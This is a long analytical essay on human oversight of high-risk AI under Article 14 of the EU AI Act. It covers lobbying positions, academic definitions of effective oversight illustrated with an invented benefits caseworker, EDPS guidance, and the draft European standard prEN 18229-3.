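### A control for the organisation or a power for the people affected

Industry treated oversight as a control inside the organisation that uses the system. The best argument for this is that an overseer can stop a wrong rejection before it reaches the applicant, or a dangerous machine before it injures someone, while a complaint usually comes after the harm and only from a person who knows that something went wrong. It also makes sense to give the deployer much of the responsibility because it controls the staff, the workload and the procedures.

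The campaigners' best argument is that internal control depends on the good faith of the organisation being controlled. In the Joint Research Centre's hiring and lending experiment, professionals said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Uber's two-person review looked adequate until drivers challenged it on appeal and the judges asked for evidence that it had happened. Without a right to sue, the drivers would have had to accept the company's description of the review.

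That case also shows the limits of relying on the people affected to challenge decisions. The appeal ruling came two years after the first judgment, and the drivers needed support from a union and a specialist non-profit. Few rejected job applicants have either kind of support. Individual complaints are also a poor way to find errors that show up only across thousands of decisions, which is partly why the campaigners also wanted impact assessments and a public register.

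Human review and complaints work better together. A complaint is more useful if a competent person reviewed the original decision and can explain it, and a reviewer has more reason to be careful if someone may later challenge her work. The coalition therefore seems to have missed an opportunity by saying nothing about the overseer. Its joint statements did not call for limits on caseloads or a minimum time for review, and the Act includes neither.

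### What became law

The Act partly met most of the campaigners' demands. Parliament had wanted nearly all deployers of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III to assess the systems' impact on fundamental rights. The assessment would have covered their plans for human oversight, complaints and redress. Deployers that couldn't find a way to mitigate the risks would have been barred from using the system. The Act requires an assessment mainly from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. Most private employers don't have to do one before they use hiring software.

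The database has a similar gap. Public authorities must register their use of most high-risk systems, but private deployers generally don't have to, and the entries for policing and migration are not public.

People gained some individual rights. Deployers must tell them when a system listed in Annex III makes or helps to make decisions about them, and Article 86 gives them a right to an explanation of many such decisions. Any person or organisation can complain to the authority that enforces the Act. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act doesn't entitle them to a decision on it. The European Parliament had wanted people to be able to go to court if an authority failed to handle their complaint.

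Collective redress became law in a limited form. The Act falls under the EU's directive on representative actions, which lets approved organisations sue on behalf of consumers. This could help people treated unfairly by a lender's software, but it is less clear that it would help job applicants, who may not count as consumers. The Act also requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but it leaves out Parliament's proposed requirement for consultation "with a view to reaching an agreement".

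Industry won more flexible wording in Article 14 and an exemption from the high-risk category for some systems. It didn't win the freedom to divide the main duties by contract, because the Act assigns some to the provider and others to the deployer.

Under the AI Act, the applicant whom the recruiter rejected in a few seconds can find out that software scored her, ask for an explanation and complain to an authority. But the Act does not entitle her to have a person look at her CV again, so she would have to rely on the GDPR for that.

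### The guidelines and the Omnibus

The campaigners kept their focus after the Act passed. When the Commission prepared guidelines on the banned practices and the definition of an AI system, a smaller coalition responded with EDRi's *Human rights and justice must be at the heart* (2025). The statement described "grave loopholes" in the Act, particularly in policing and migration. It doesn't discuss overseers, but the consultation wasn't about Article 14.

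Two of its demands still affect when oversight applies. The groups feared that developers would turn an AI system into a simpler rule-based one to escape the Act, even though the risks stayed the same. Article 14 would not require an overseer for such a system. They pointed to SyRI, a Dutch system that seemed simple and explainable but had devastating consequences.

The coalition also wanted at least 24 hours to pass before a facial recognition search could count as retrospective. The police may use real-time identification in public spaces only in narrow circumstances, but retrospective searches are generally allowed as a high-risk use. AlgorithmWatch's *Upcoming Commission Guidelines on the AI Act Implementation* makes clear that the groups would have preferred to ban retrospective searches too. A longer delay would at least reduce the number of searches that depend on the two-person rule,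 which national law can waive for the police.

In October 2025 the industry group DIGITALEUROPE (2025) urged EU institutions to "refrain from introducing new legislation on the use of AI in workplace contexts", and cited the AI Act's requirements for human oversight as one of the existing safeguards. Four months later, DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) called for a fast-track delay to the high-risk requirements, to avoid "a compliance cliff driven by missing standards and guidance". Companies can't easily comply without those standards, but the delay also meant that workers would have to wait for a safeguard DIGITALEUROPE had used to argue against new laws.

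A joint industry letter published by DIGITALEUROPE (2026) in March estimated that compliance would initially cost €600,000, including certification and staff, and reduce a smaller company's profits by 30–40%. The Commission's own impact assessment had estimated €319,000. The larger estimate covers much more than human oversight, so it doesn't show whether paying competent overseers is a large part of the cost.

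Another trade association, CCIA Europe (2026), objected to the Commission's plan to let the start date vary and asked for fixed deadlines in December 2027 and August 2028. The Omnibus adopted those dates but didn't reopen Article 14, even though *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a policy brief based on interviews and a focus group, had called human oversight "a recurring concern" and recommended updating the provisions.

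## Article 14 of the EU AI Act: academic definitions of effective oversight

Lawmakers argued over how well an overseer must understand a high-risk system but never defined the effective oversight that Article 14 requires. Academics have since proposed definitions, but they disagree mainly about whether effectiveness depends on what the overseer can do or on what the overseer achieves.

An invented example helps to compare the definitions. A caseworker in a benefits office must sign off 240 decisions a day that software has drafted. If she works eight hours without a break, she has two minutes for each. The software gets 12 of the 240 (5%) wrong. She corrects four of these but also changes six decisions that were right.

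| | She leaves the decision alone | She changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Software was right (228) | 222 right | 6 now wrong |
| Software was wrong (12) | 8 still wrong | 4 now right |

The office therefore sends out 14 wrong decisions, two more than the software would have made alone. The caseworker disagrees with the machine ten times a day, unlike the recruiter who approves every rejection, so a rule against token involvement might not cover her.

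### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from what they take to be its main purpose, which is to reduce risk. A person can reliably avert a risk only if some available action would avert it, she can actually take that action, she knows about both the risk and the action, and she wants to avert it. An overseer is therefore effective if and only if she has:

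- causal power, meaning that she can make a "sufficient" difference to whatever matters in the case, such as the system or its effects;
- epistemic access, meaning "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation";
- self-control, meaning that she can decide on any course of action open to her and follow through with it;
- fitting intentions, meaning intentions that suit her role or some other relevant standard.

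The caseworker has causal power because the office sends out whatever she decides. She would lack it if the office routinely ignored her changes or if she had a stop button that didn't work.

Her epistemic access is doubtful, because two minutes may be enough to compare a declared income with a payslip but not to find out why a claimant's income varies from month to month. Self-control includes the ability to keep paying attention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles with so little to do that any normal person's mind would wander. The caseworker has plenty to do, but by her 200th file she may be too tired to concentrate.

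An overseer has fitting intentions if she aims to reduce risks while giving other interests their due weight. The caseworker may want to get every claim right, but if her manager judges her by the number of files she clears, she may start to care more about clearing them. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict for a human resources manager who must prevent unfairness but also invite only the best candidates to interview.

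So the caseworker counts as an overseer on this account, but probably not an effective one. The 14 errors don't prove she is ineffective, because the definition concerns her situation rather than her score, but they are evidence of it. An overseer has enough knowledge if she knows enough to achieve her objectives, and someone who regularly adds more errors than she removes presumably doesn't know enough.

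Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave the words "sufficient" and "fitting" vague, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of oversight. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and call an overseer effective if she is effective enough for her context. They don't specify how effective is enough, which an inspector would most need to know.

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome, and they sum up effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. So an overseer who means well but is ineffective isn't morally responsible for the risks she fails to avert. If the caseworker misses errors because two minutes is too short, the manager who set her workload may be responsible. They warn against applying this directly in court, because legal definitions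 of responsibility vary.

A fatal crash in Arizona shows how hard it can be to apply the conditions to a real person. In March 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian while the safety driver was looking down. According to *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, the car first warned the driver 0.2 seconds before the impact, roughly a human reaction time. At that point the driver had almost no causal power. But a driver watching the road might have seen the pedestrian earlier, so the lapse in attention mattered too. The driver had spent the 19 minutes before the crash with nothing to do. Investigators criticised Uber's safety culture, but all the criminal liability fell on the driver.

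The four conditions cover most of Article 14. The abilities to override an output and to stop the system correspond to causal power and self-control, and the abilities to understand the system and interpret its output correspond to epistemic access. Fitting intentions have almost no equivalent, because the Act regulates people's actions rather than their motives. Sterz and colleagues also point out that Article 14 never mentions the system's input. This omission is serious for the caseworker, who can't tell that a decision is wrong if the software used last year's income and she sees only the result.

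They also find the article's list uneven, because it includes both a concrete item, such as a stop button, and an open-ended one, such as understanding a system's limitations. It names automation bias but leaves out tiredness, low motivation and every other bias. Even accountability can work against good oversight. An overseer who has to file a report each time she overrules the system may check more carefully, or she may stop overruling it.

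### Does signing every decision count as oversight?

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, would question whether the caseworker's sign-off is oversight at all. They define the familiar "loop" terms by cause and effect:

- A person is in the loop if the process can't produce an effective decision without her contribution.
- A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default, but she can intervene to prevent, modify or override a decision, or to change the process itself.

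Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. The caseworker's mandatory signature is a gate, however routine it becomes, so she is in the loop. If the office instead sent out every decision at five o'clock unless she had stopped it, she would be on the loop, even if she read the same files for the same two minutes. On an older ten-level scale of automation, the move from approval to veto is one more step towards machine control, but Baum and Laux think it gives the person a different kind of role.

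They define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to consciously monitor operations and intervene if necessary, to substantially reduce the risks AI creates. They conclude that overseers, in that role, are on the loop. A person whose signature the process needs is part of that process, so someone else should be checking it.

One person can hold both roles. If the office trained the caseworker to look for patterns of error and let her suspend the software, she would be an overseer while doing that work. Baum and Laux see a risk in this, because taking part in a process makes it harder to be critical of it. They suggest adding an independent overseer at another level of the organisation, or designing the system to show where the caseworker's judgment differs from an independent benchmark.

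The definition doesn't fully fit the Act. Article 14 pays particular attention to automation bias in systems that give recommendations for people to decide on, and those people are usually in the loop. It also requires two people to confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it. Banks likewise expects courts to assign oversight under the Act to the judges who review each output. Baum and Laux say they aren't trying to interpret the Act's terms. Their definition is useful for designing oversight, but an employer would be unwise to conclude from it that people who approve decisions can't legally be overseers.

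They also use the distinction to compare the Act with the GDPR. As worded, Article 22 of the GDPR seems to require only a person in the decision chain, whereas Article 14 requires someone able to oversee effectively. A well-prepared person on the loop may therefore protect people better than one in the loop who approves everything. This is right about the wording, but the gap is narrower in practice because the 2018 guidelines and the Amsterdam appeal court both required more than a person's presence.

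A person on the loop can act at three different times:

- In synchronous oversight, she can step in before a decision takes effect. She might watch in real time, or review a batch of decisions before the office releases them.
- In asynchronous oversight, she reviews past decisions, for example in a weekly audit, and changes how the system will behave in future.
- In anticipatory oversight, she sets limits in advance and revises them in light of how the system behaves, an approach that *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) develops for AI agents.

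Only synchronous oversight can prevent a wrong decision in a particular claimant's case. A team leader who reads the week's files on Friday might discover that the software mishandles irregular earnings, and fixing this could prevent more errors than the caseworker catches in a month. But claimants who had already received wrong decisions would still have to appeal.

Baum and Laux separate a person's causal role from how independently she thinks. They use the term complementary intelligence for cases where she could in principle have reached the same judgment without the machine, and hybrid intelligence for cases where she couldn't, because the machine has shaped how she sees the problem. They describe an intensive-care doctor who has used a warning system for so long that she has adopted its criteria for which patients are in danger. She can still override an alert, but her judgment is no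 longer a fully independent check. The same could happen to the caseworker after a year of seeing which claims the software flags as suspicious.

### Judging oversight by the harm it prevents

In the summer of 2025, researchers from computer science, psychology, law and philosophy spent a week discussing human oversight at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents the framework that came out of the seminar. It defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Under this definition, one or more people must monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law indicates that they should.

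The framework measures effectiveness by "the reduced likelihood of occurrence and severity of harms" that arise from the system's operation. The caseworker's activity is deliberate, and she both monitors and intervenes, so she counts as an overseer. Whether she is effective depends on which harms one counts, and Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways to reduce harm:

- handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence;
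- error detection, in which a person spots bad outputs and decides whether to override them;
- synergy, in which a person corrects the bad outputs and leaves the good ones alone, up to the point where person and system together do better than either alone.

The caseworker partly succeeds if the goal is error detection, because she removes a third of the software's errors, but she fails at synergy, because her own mistakes outnumber her corrections. The wording of the definition doesn't settle which test applies, or whether a mistake she introduces is a harm that arises "from the system operations". It makes sense to count such a mistake, since a claimant who wrongly loses a benefit is just as badly off whether a person or the software made the mistake.

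She could still have reduced harm, even though she increased the number of errors. For example, the four errors she corrected might each have left someone unable to pay the rent, while the six she introduced were small overpayments. Her work does more good than harm only if the errors she corrects are, on average, more than one and a half times as harmful as those she introduces. The office can't find this out by counting how often she overrides the software.

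She can't find it out either, which is a good reason to have more than one layer of oversight. Gaube and colleagues recommend at least three:

- Real-time oversight covers individual outputs before they do harm. This is the caseworker's job.
- Systemic oversight covers patterns across many cases, and can lead to retraining the model or changing the staff's tasks. An analyst in the benefits office might compare the caseworker's changes with the results of later appeals.
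- Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. A compliance officer might require the agency to retrain the model, for example.

Information has to move between the layers. If the caseworker suspects that the software misreads self-employed people's income, she needs a way to tell someone who can change it. The same person can work in more than one layer, but the organisation must assign each task explicitly. Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. Using the template in the hiring case, they found that two people were formally responsible for oversight, so each might have relied on the other.

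This definition and the four conditions are largely compatible, and Kevin Baum and Markus Langer worked on both. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues summarise the seminar and state that effectiveness depends on the four conditions. The conditions describe what makes good oversight likely, and reduced harm shows whether it happened. Because these papers share authors, they are weaker evidence of a broad consensus than their number suggests.

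### How much the person can change

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* uses the oracle machine, a concept from the theory of computation, to describe how much a person can affect a system's result. This is a theoretical computer that can pause to ask an outside source a question, then continue using the answer. In this model, the software is the machine and the human is the outside source. A question is "real" only if different answers could lead to different outputs. The power to stop the machine doesn't count, because stopping it produces no output.

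The paper uses this to distinguish three arrangements:

- In trivial monitoring, the machine asks no real questions. It calculates the same result whoever is watching, and the person can only accept or stop it. In mathematical terms, the machine computes a total function by itself.
- In an endpoint action, the machine asks exactly one real question, and the person's answer is the final output. This corresponds to a many-one reduction.
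- In an involved interaction, the machine asks more than one real question, possibly with no fixed limit. This corresponds to a Turing reduction, which lets a machine solve more problems with the same source of answers.

The caseworker can replace a decision with a different one, so her oversight is an endpoint action. If she could only approve or block the decision, she would be a trivial monitor. Her oversight would become an involved interaction if the software prompted her for information along the way, such as whether a payment into the claimant's account was wages or a loan from a relative, and her answers determined the next question.

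The paper recommends that the law push companies towards at least endpoint actions, and ideally involved interaction. A person who takes part earlier can bring knowledge that the software lacks and may notice a problem before it affects the result. According to the paper, the GDPR and Article 14 make clear that trivial monitoring isn't enough, but don't specify what companies should build instead.

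If the caseworker and the software have exchanged a dozen questions and answers, though, it may be impossible to tell which of them caused a wrong decision. The paper therefore argues that giving people more influence unavoidably makes it harder to explain the result and assign responsibility for it. It suggests that courts could learn from British asbestos cases in which several employers had exposed a worker to the fibres and nobody could prove whose had caused the illness. Those courts divided liability according to how much each employer had added to the risk.

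The model describes how much influence a person has but not how well she uses it. Two arrangements can be equivalent in theory and very different for a human. In the paper's example, answering 20 yes-or-no questions is equivalent to choosing once from a list of 2²⁰ options, which is more than a million. More influence wouldn't necessarily help the caseworker, who already has enough to introduce six errors a day.

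### What the EU's data protection supervisor adopted

Others have begun to use the definitions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study based on workshops and research into job design, quotes the four conditions and adds advice on interfaces that make the work motivating. The most important official adoption so far is in the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the paper that discusses the Durham police tool.

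Sterz and colleagues treat "meaningful" and "effective" as synonyms, but the EDPS defines them separately. Oversight is meaningful if a person's active involvement improves the system's decisions and isn't merely a formality. The person must be able to monitor the system substantively. Oversight is effective if it tangibly improves outcomes by preventing or reducing harm, promoting fairness, and making decisions better, more reliable and more accountable.

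The two definitions overlap more than their separate labels suggest, because both require better decisions. The caseworker is actively involved, and her role is more than a formality, but she makes the decisions less accurate overall, so she would probably fail both. It would have been more useful to call oversight "meaningful" when the person has a real chance to influence the decision, and "effective" when the oversight succeeds. The caseworker's oversight would then be meaningful but ineffective.

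The EDPS restates the four conditions but replaces self-control with "agency", meaning that the overseer must be able to override the system when appropriate. This makes the condition harder to distinguish from causal power and omits the point about attention. But the EDPS puts more emphasis on the employer. It doesn't want individual overseers to bear sole responsibility for meeting the conditions, and it asks organisations to provide fair working conditions, training and enough time.

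Two of the EDPS's examples show how management and working conditions can undermine human oversight. Between 2016 and 2019, Robodebt, an Australian system, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy. The EDPS attributes this failure of fitting intentions to management. In Poland, job centre advisers could override an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups for different levels of support. But they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

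The paper is influential guidance at most. The EDPS says the paper doesn't offer any legal interpretation, so a company can't cite its definitions as the meaning of Article 14.

### Should the law require capacities or results?

In an early legal analysis of the Commission's proposal, *'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act*, Enqvist (2023) asked what must be overseen, when and by whom. Enqvist found the proposal's answers incomplete and unclear in places, and warned against placing too much trust in providers to secure the infrastructure for oversight.

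The final Act still relies heavily on providers, who must identify suitable oversight measures and either build them into the system or leave them for the deployer to carry out. A provider could tell a benefits office to have a trained person review every decision, and the office could follow that instruction while giving the reviewer 240 decisions a day. The provider wouldn't know about this workload, and Article 26 doesn't limit it.

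The text of Article 14 mostly supports a reading based on overseers' capacities. It requires providers to supply the system so that overseers "are enabled" to understand, interpret, override and stop it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads this as requiring that a person be able to override the system, not merely be present. Practical guidance tends to take the same approach. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the article into questions for employers, such as who is responsible for oversight and whether overseers have enough training to recognise the risks. An employer could answer all of these questions well without knowing how many errors its overseers catch.

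But Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective, with the aim of reducing risks. Sterz and colleagues infer that the measures must be capable of achieving this aim, at least to some minimum degree. A court could therefore treat poor results as evidence that the capacities did not exist in practice.

The policy brief *Human oversight done right* argued for going further while the Act was still a proposal. It said Article 14 should acknowledge that people often can't judge an algorithm's recommendations accurately, and called for tests of whether human oversight was suited to preventing harmful outcomes. The caseworker's situation is a good argument for this view. She can override any decision, and the office could truthfully say that she has training and authority, but only the results show that claimants would be slightly better off without her review.

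Results are hard to use as a legal standard, however, because a real office would not know which 12 decisions were wrong. It would need experienced staff to re-examine a sample of files, spending much more than two minutes on each, and they would disagree on some claims. Baum and Laux add that there is no ground truth for what counts as "safe enough".

Small samples can also mislead. If each of the caseworker's changes were as likely to fix an error as to create one, four or fewer of her ten daily changes would still be good on about 38% of days, so it would be unfair to judge her on a single day. An office can learn a lot more from a month of data. If she made 80 good changes and 120 bad ones over 20 working days, chance alone would produce a result that poor less than 1% of the time.

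Judging oversight only by its results also undervalues readiness. If the software made no errors for a month, even the best overseer would prevent no harm. Baum and Laux account for this by counting what a watchful person would have prevented. Airport security can measure watchfulness with screening software that adds fictional threats to X-ray images at unpredictable moments and tells the operator whether she caught them. The EDPS recommends the technique because it keeps people alert, but it also produces a detection rate without waiting for a real threat. The benefits office could similarly plant a few files with known errors, if it removed them before any decisions went out.

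The stronger position is to require capacities by law before an organisation uses a system, then use results to check whether those capacities exist. The organisation should answer for poor results because it controls the workload, the information on the screen and the choice of software. The caseworker would then not be punished for failing at a job that few people could do well. This approach would cost more than a checklist, a problem that *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) examines in detail.

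### Dignity and accountability

Many people want oversight for reasons other than reducing harm, which both sides of this argument assume is its purpose. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) notes that oversight can promote dignity, legitimacy and accountability. Sterz and colleagues quote Enqvist, who understands human-centred AI as including the aim to "safeguard individual rights and increase human well-being". At the Dagstuhl seminar, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg listed human autonomy and accountability among the possible objectives of oversight, but regarded the AI Act's concept as much narrower.

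Sterz and colleagues chose to focus on risk and saw no inherent conflict with these other aims. The caseworker example shows how one could arise. If the only goal is fewer errors, and the office can't give the caseworker more time, it should stop her reviews, which would cut mistakes from 14 to 12. But a claimant might object to losing her income without a person considering her case, even if the decision was correct.

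One reply is that the results test already includes dignity, because Article 14 covers risks to fundamental rights and Article 1 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects human dignity. A decision that treats someone as a mere file could then count as a harm in itself. This reading is reasonable, but it makes the test much harder to apply, because an insult to dignity can't be compared with a wrong payment by counting errors.

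The objection is also weaker for this caseworker than for human decision-makers in general. She never speaks to the claimants, and in two minutes she can hardly consider their circumstances or write reasons they could challenge. Keeping her for the sake of accountability would be worse, because her signature would mainly give the office someone to blame for mistakes she had no time to find. Claimants who want a person to take them seriously would gain more from a proper hearing when they contest a decision than from her signature on all 240.

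## The draft European standard: human oversight as product requirements

The draft European technical standard prEN 18229-3 turns Article 14 of the AI Act into requirements for products. If the European Commission accepts the final version, it will probably influence how companies build high-risk systems more than any definition in this debate so far, because companies will find it harder to ignore than academic definitions of effective oversight.

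### How a standard gets legal force

Since 1985, EU product laws have often set general requirements and left the technical detail to standards. The Commission requests a standard from a recognised standards organisation, checks the result and cites it in the Official Journal. For AI, it sent the request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are the standards bodies of 34 countries.

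Following a harmonised standard is voluntary. But Galvagna (2023) explains in *Inclusive AI governance* that inspectors must assume a product designed to the standard complies with the law unless they can show otherwise. A company that followed the standard is therefore harder to punish, while one that chose another method has to justify it. This gives vendors a strong reason to do what the standard requires and little legal reason to do more.

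This system works best when the law is precise. EU law on boats sets maximum noise levels in decibels, for example, so engineers only have to work out how to meet and measure them. The AI Act sets no comparable threshold for whether an overseer can "properly understand" a system. Galvagna, writing for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, warned before the Act passed that such vague requirements would leave political decisions to standards committees.

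The presumption of compliance also covers only the requirements for the system itself, including Article 14, and not the employer's duties under Article 26. An employer could use a hiring tool that meets every clause of the standard and still give a recruiter a few seconds for each CV.

### Who writes it

CEN and CENELEC set up the committee responsible for the standard, Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), in June 2021. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates lobbying, identified 143 participants. More than half came from companies or consultancies, 16% from academia and 9% from civil society. The group presented these figures to the Commission and asked whether a few large technology firms could capture the process.

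The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the number of registered experts at more than 200. The Commission accepted that industry had a majority and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. It also said that far more civil society groups and experts in fundamental rights were taking part than for other product safety laws. Those laws are an undemanding comparison, since most concern physical hazards and seldom raise questions about discrimination or privacy.

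A year later the European Commission cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that 146 of 195 eligible people answered and that they may not be representative. The two counts don't necessarily conflict, because Corporate Europe Observatory grouped consultancies with companies and some of the survey's "independents" may be consultants. Neither count shows who drafts the clauses or whose comments change them.

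Outsiders can't easily find out, because CEN and CENELEC don't publish the committee's minutes or its members' affiliations. Corporate Europe Observatory complained about this in July 2025 to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. The Commission argued that working documents aren't law and that releasing them would harm the two organisations' commercial interests. The Ombudsman found no maladministration on 25 November 2026, according to the case record published with the reply of the European Commission (2026). Two days later, she still asked the Commission for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

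### What the draft covers

A broader standard on trustworthy AI first covered human oversight in Part 1, alongside logging and transparency. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a Serbian catalogue entry, shows that in March 2026 Part 3 covered both human oversight and transparency. By August, Part 3 covered only human oversight. The scope published in BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework* covers all sectors and mainly addresses organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service.

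DIN, the German standards body, sells the draft at prices from €105.20 but publishes its contents list for free in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The list shows which subjects the committee chose to regulate, but not how strict the requirements are.

The draft standard's main chapter opens with the objectives of oversight, then covers identifying risk scenarios, the "reaction timeframe", and selecting and documenting measures. This focus on risk is a more useful starting point than asking whether a human is in the loop, because a person who can't act in time can't prevent the harm. A recruiter may have days to correct a wrong rejection if the employer hasn't sent it yet, while a patient whose insulin pump miscalculates a dose may have minutes.

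The draft then sets out three categories of measure. A hiring tool could use all of them:

- Retrospective review: a recruiter re-examines a sample of last week's rejections.
- Alert-triggered intervention: the software warns her when it suddenly rejects far more applicants than usual, and she pauses it.
- Continuous monitoring: someone watches the system's behaviour while it runs.

None of these headings clearly describes the recruiter's job, which is to approve each rejection before it goes out. Her approval might count as retrospective review if that term includes checking a score before anyone acts on it. If the term covers only checks on completed decisions, it would correspond to what Baum and Laux call asynchronous oversight, which can improve the system but comes too late to help the applicant.

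Alerts have a different weakness, since they only help with problems that the system or its monitoring software can detect. People can become more likely to miss the other problems. The breast-screening readers, for example, missed more cancers when the AI failed to flag them.

One clause is headed "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". A ship's gun that has five seconds to stop a missile is an obvious example, although the Act doesn't cover military systems. Admitting that such cases exist is sensible, but how well the clause protects people depends on what the provider must do next. Requiring strict limits in advance would protect people much better than only requiring the provider to explain why nobody could intervene, and the heading could fit either requirement.

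The next clause covers "overload and conflict". Its heading is the closest in the contents list to the problem of the benefits caseworker with 240 decisions a day, but the heading alone doesn't show whether the clause would reduce her workload.

### Four ways to intervene

Article 14 mentions disregarding, overriding and reversing an output in a single line. The draft has a separate clause on each, and another on bringing the system to a safe state. In ordinary language, the recruiter disregards a score if she ignores it and judges the CV herself. She overrides the output if she changes "reject" to "interview", and reverses it if she withdraws a rejection that has already taken effect.

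These functions need different software. A tool might let her change a score on screen but not recall the email it triggered. An inspector should notice this more easily by checking separate clauses than by asking generally whether she can intervene.

What counts as a safe state also depends on the product. Pausing a hiring tool causes delay but little immediate danger. An insulin pump that stops could harm a patient who needs a steady supply, so its designers have to decide what the pump should do after someone interrupts it.

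The draft covers automation bias in two clauses, one on awareness and one on testing. The testing clause may be more valuable, because trained doctors and radiologists have often followed wrong advice in experiments. But both clauses fit on one page, which leaves little room for a detailed test method.

Remote biometric identification gets much more space, with five clauses over about two pages. They include technical measures to prevent the release of unreviewed identifications and mechanisms to keep the reviewers independent. The committee had a specific requirement to work from, the Act's two-person rule.

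### What the vendor can leave to the employer

Article 14 allows vendors to leave oversight measures to the deployer, and the draft sets conditions for doing so. One heading in the draft refers to "limitations on residual risk", meaning the risk that remains after other safeguards. A firm limit could stop a vendor from selling unreliable software on the assumption that the deployer's staff will catch its mistakes.

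When oversight was still in Part 1 of the standard, VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a commentary from the German electrical engineering association, described what the standard would cover. It expected the instructions for use to specify technical and organisational measures, and the competence that the deployer's overseers need. The standard can therefore affect employers indirectly, because Article 26 requires deployers to follow those instructions. A vendor could state, for example, that its accuracy claims assume at least five minutes of review per CV.

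Such a minimum would be hard to impose through the standard itself. The Commission reviews drafts against a checklist, under which requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not an organisation's "competence or resources". The number of recruiters an employer hires is a matter of resources. The checklist also calls for reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices.

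These criteria make sense for product standards, since a manufacturer can't control its customers' staffing. But Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight depend heavily on the workplace. A product standard can help give the recruiter causal power, by making the override work, and epistemic access, by making the output understandable. It can do much less to keep her attentive after several hundred files, or to stop a manager from rewarding speed.

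### The international draft and the Spanish guide

The International Organization for Standardization and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, have drafted their own document, ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2024). It defines human oversight as "human control and monitoring of AI systems". It applies to every type of organisation and to the whole life of a system, and it extends an earlier ISO/IEC specification on controllability.

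This scope suits an employer better than the European draft's, because the employer is an intended reader. But the document offers only guidance. In standards language, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, and a company can't prove compliance with recommendations as it can with requirements. National bodies had until February 2026 to comment and vote on the draft.

International standards can also serve a different purpose from EU law. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, as a way to meet the Act's rules on quality management because it mainly covers risks to the organisation, while the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. A company could manage the risk of being sued over its hiring tool well while continuing to reject good applicants. The Commission's objection doesn't automatically apply to ISO/IEC 42105, but it shows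 why an international standard on the same subject can't simply replace a European one.

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has published a free, non-binding guide to Article 14 for companies that need help before the standard is ready. The guide came out of a pilot in which companies and regulators worked through the Act's requirements together.

The guide recommends a "forced error mode" to test whether users trust the system too much. The software deliberately produces a wrong answer, and the organisation checks whether the user notices. This is more demanding than a training slide about automation bias, and it resembles the EU data protection supervisor's recommendation to show fictional threats in airport scanners.

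The guide also uses two invented systems to show what information different people need. The first is software that decides on aid for families at risk of social exclusion. The officials in charge see whether its predictions came true and whether it treats similar families alike, and a rejected family learns why it was turned down and what would have to change. The second is an insulin pump. Doctors see whether its doses are having the right medical effect, and patients get an explanation they can understand.

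Unlike a product standard, the guide also covers the organisation, including some institutional oversight. It calls for a governance structure that includes managers, technicians, lawyers and auditors, and for training that ends with an assessment.

AESIA's guide is less convincing on responsibility. In the passage on automation bias, AESIA wants users to know that final responsibility is "inherent to the people who interact with the high-risk system". Elsewhere the guide places responsibility with people at both the provider and the organisation using the system, which is fairer to a caseworker who didn't choose her workload.

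### Consumer groups and trade unions

Two European consumer organisations, ANEC and BEUC, object to using standards at all for some of these questions. ANEC represents consumers in standard-setting, and BEUC is the umbrella group for national consumer associations. Their paper *For a 'Standardisation Governance Act'* (2024) proposes a legal ban on harmonised standards that define or interpret ethical values or rights in the EU Charter. The ban would also cover matters of religion or ideology, and the "domain of social partners", meaning issues for employers and unions to negotiate.

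Their main argument is about legitimacy. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held in James Elliott that a harmonised standard "forms part of EU law". Yet private organisations write these standards and sell the copyrighted text, and most of the experts come from industry. ANEC and BEUC also distinguish access from effective participation, since a charity may have a seat on a committee but no money to send someone to every meeting.

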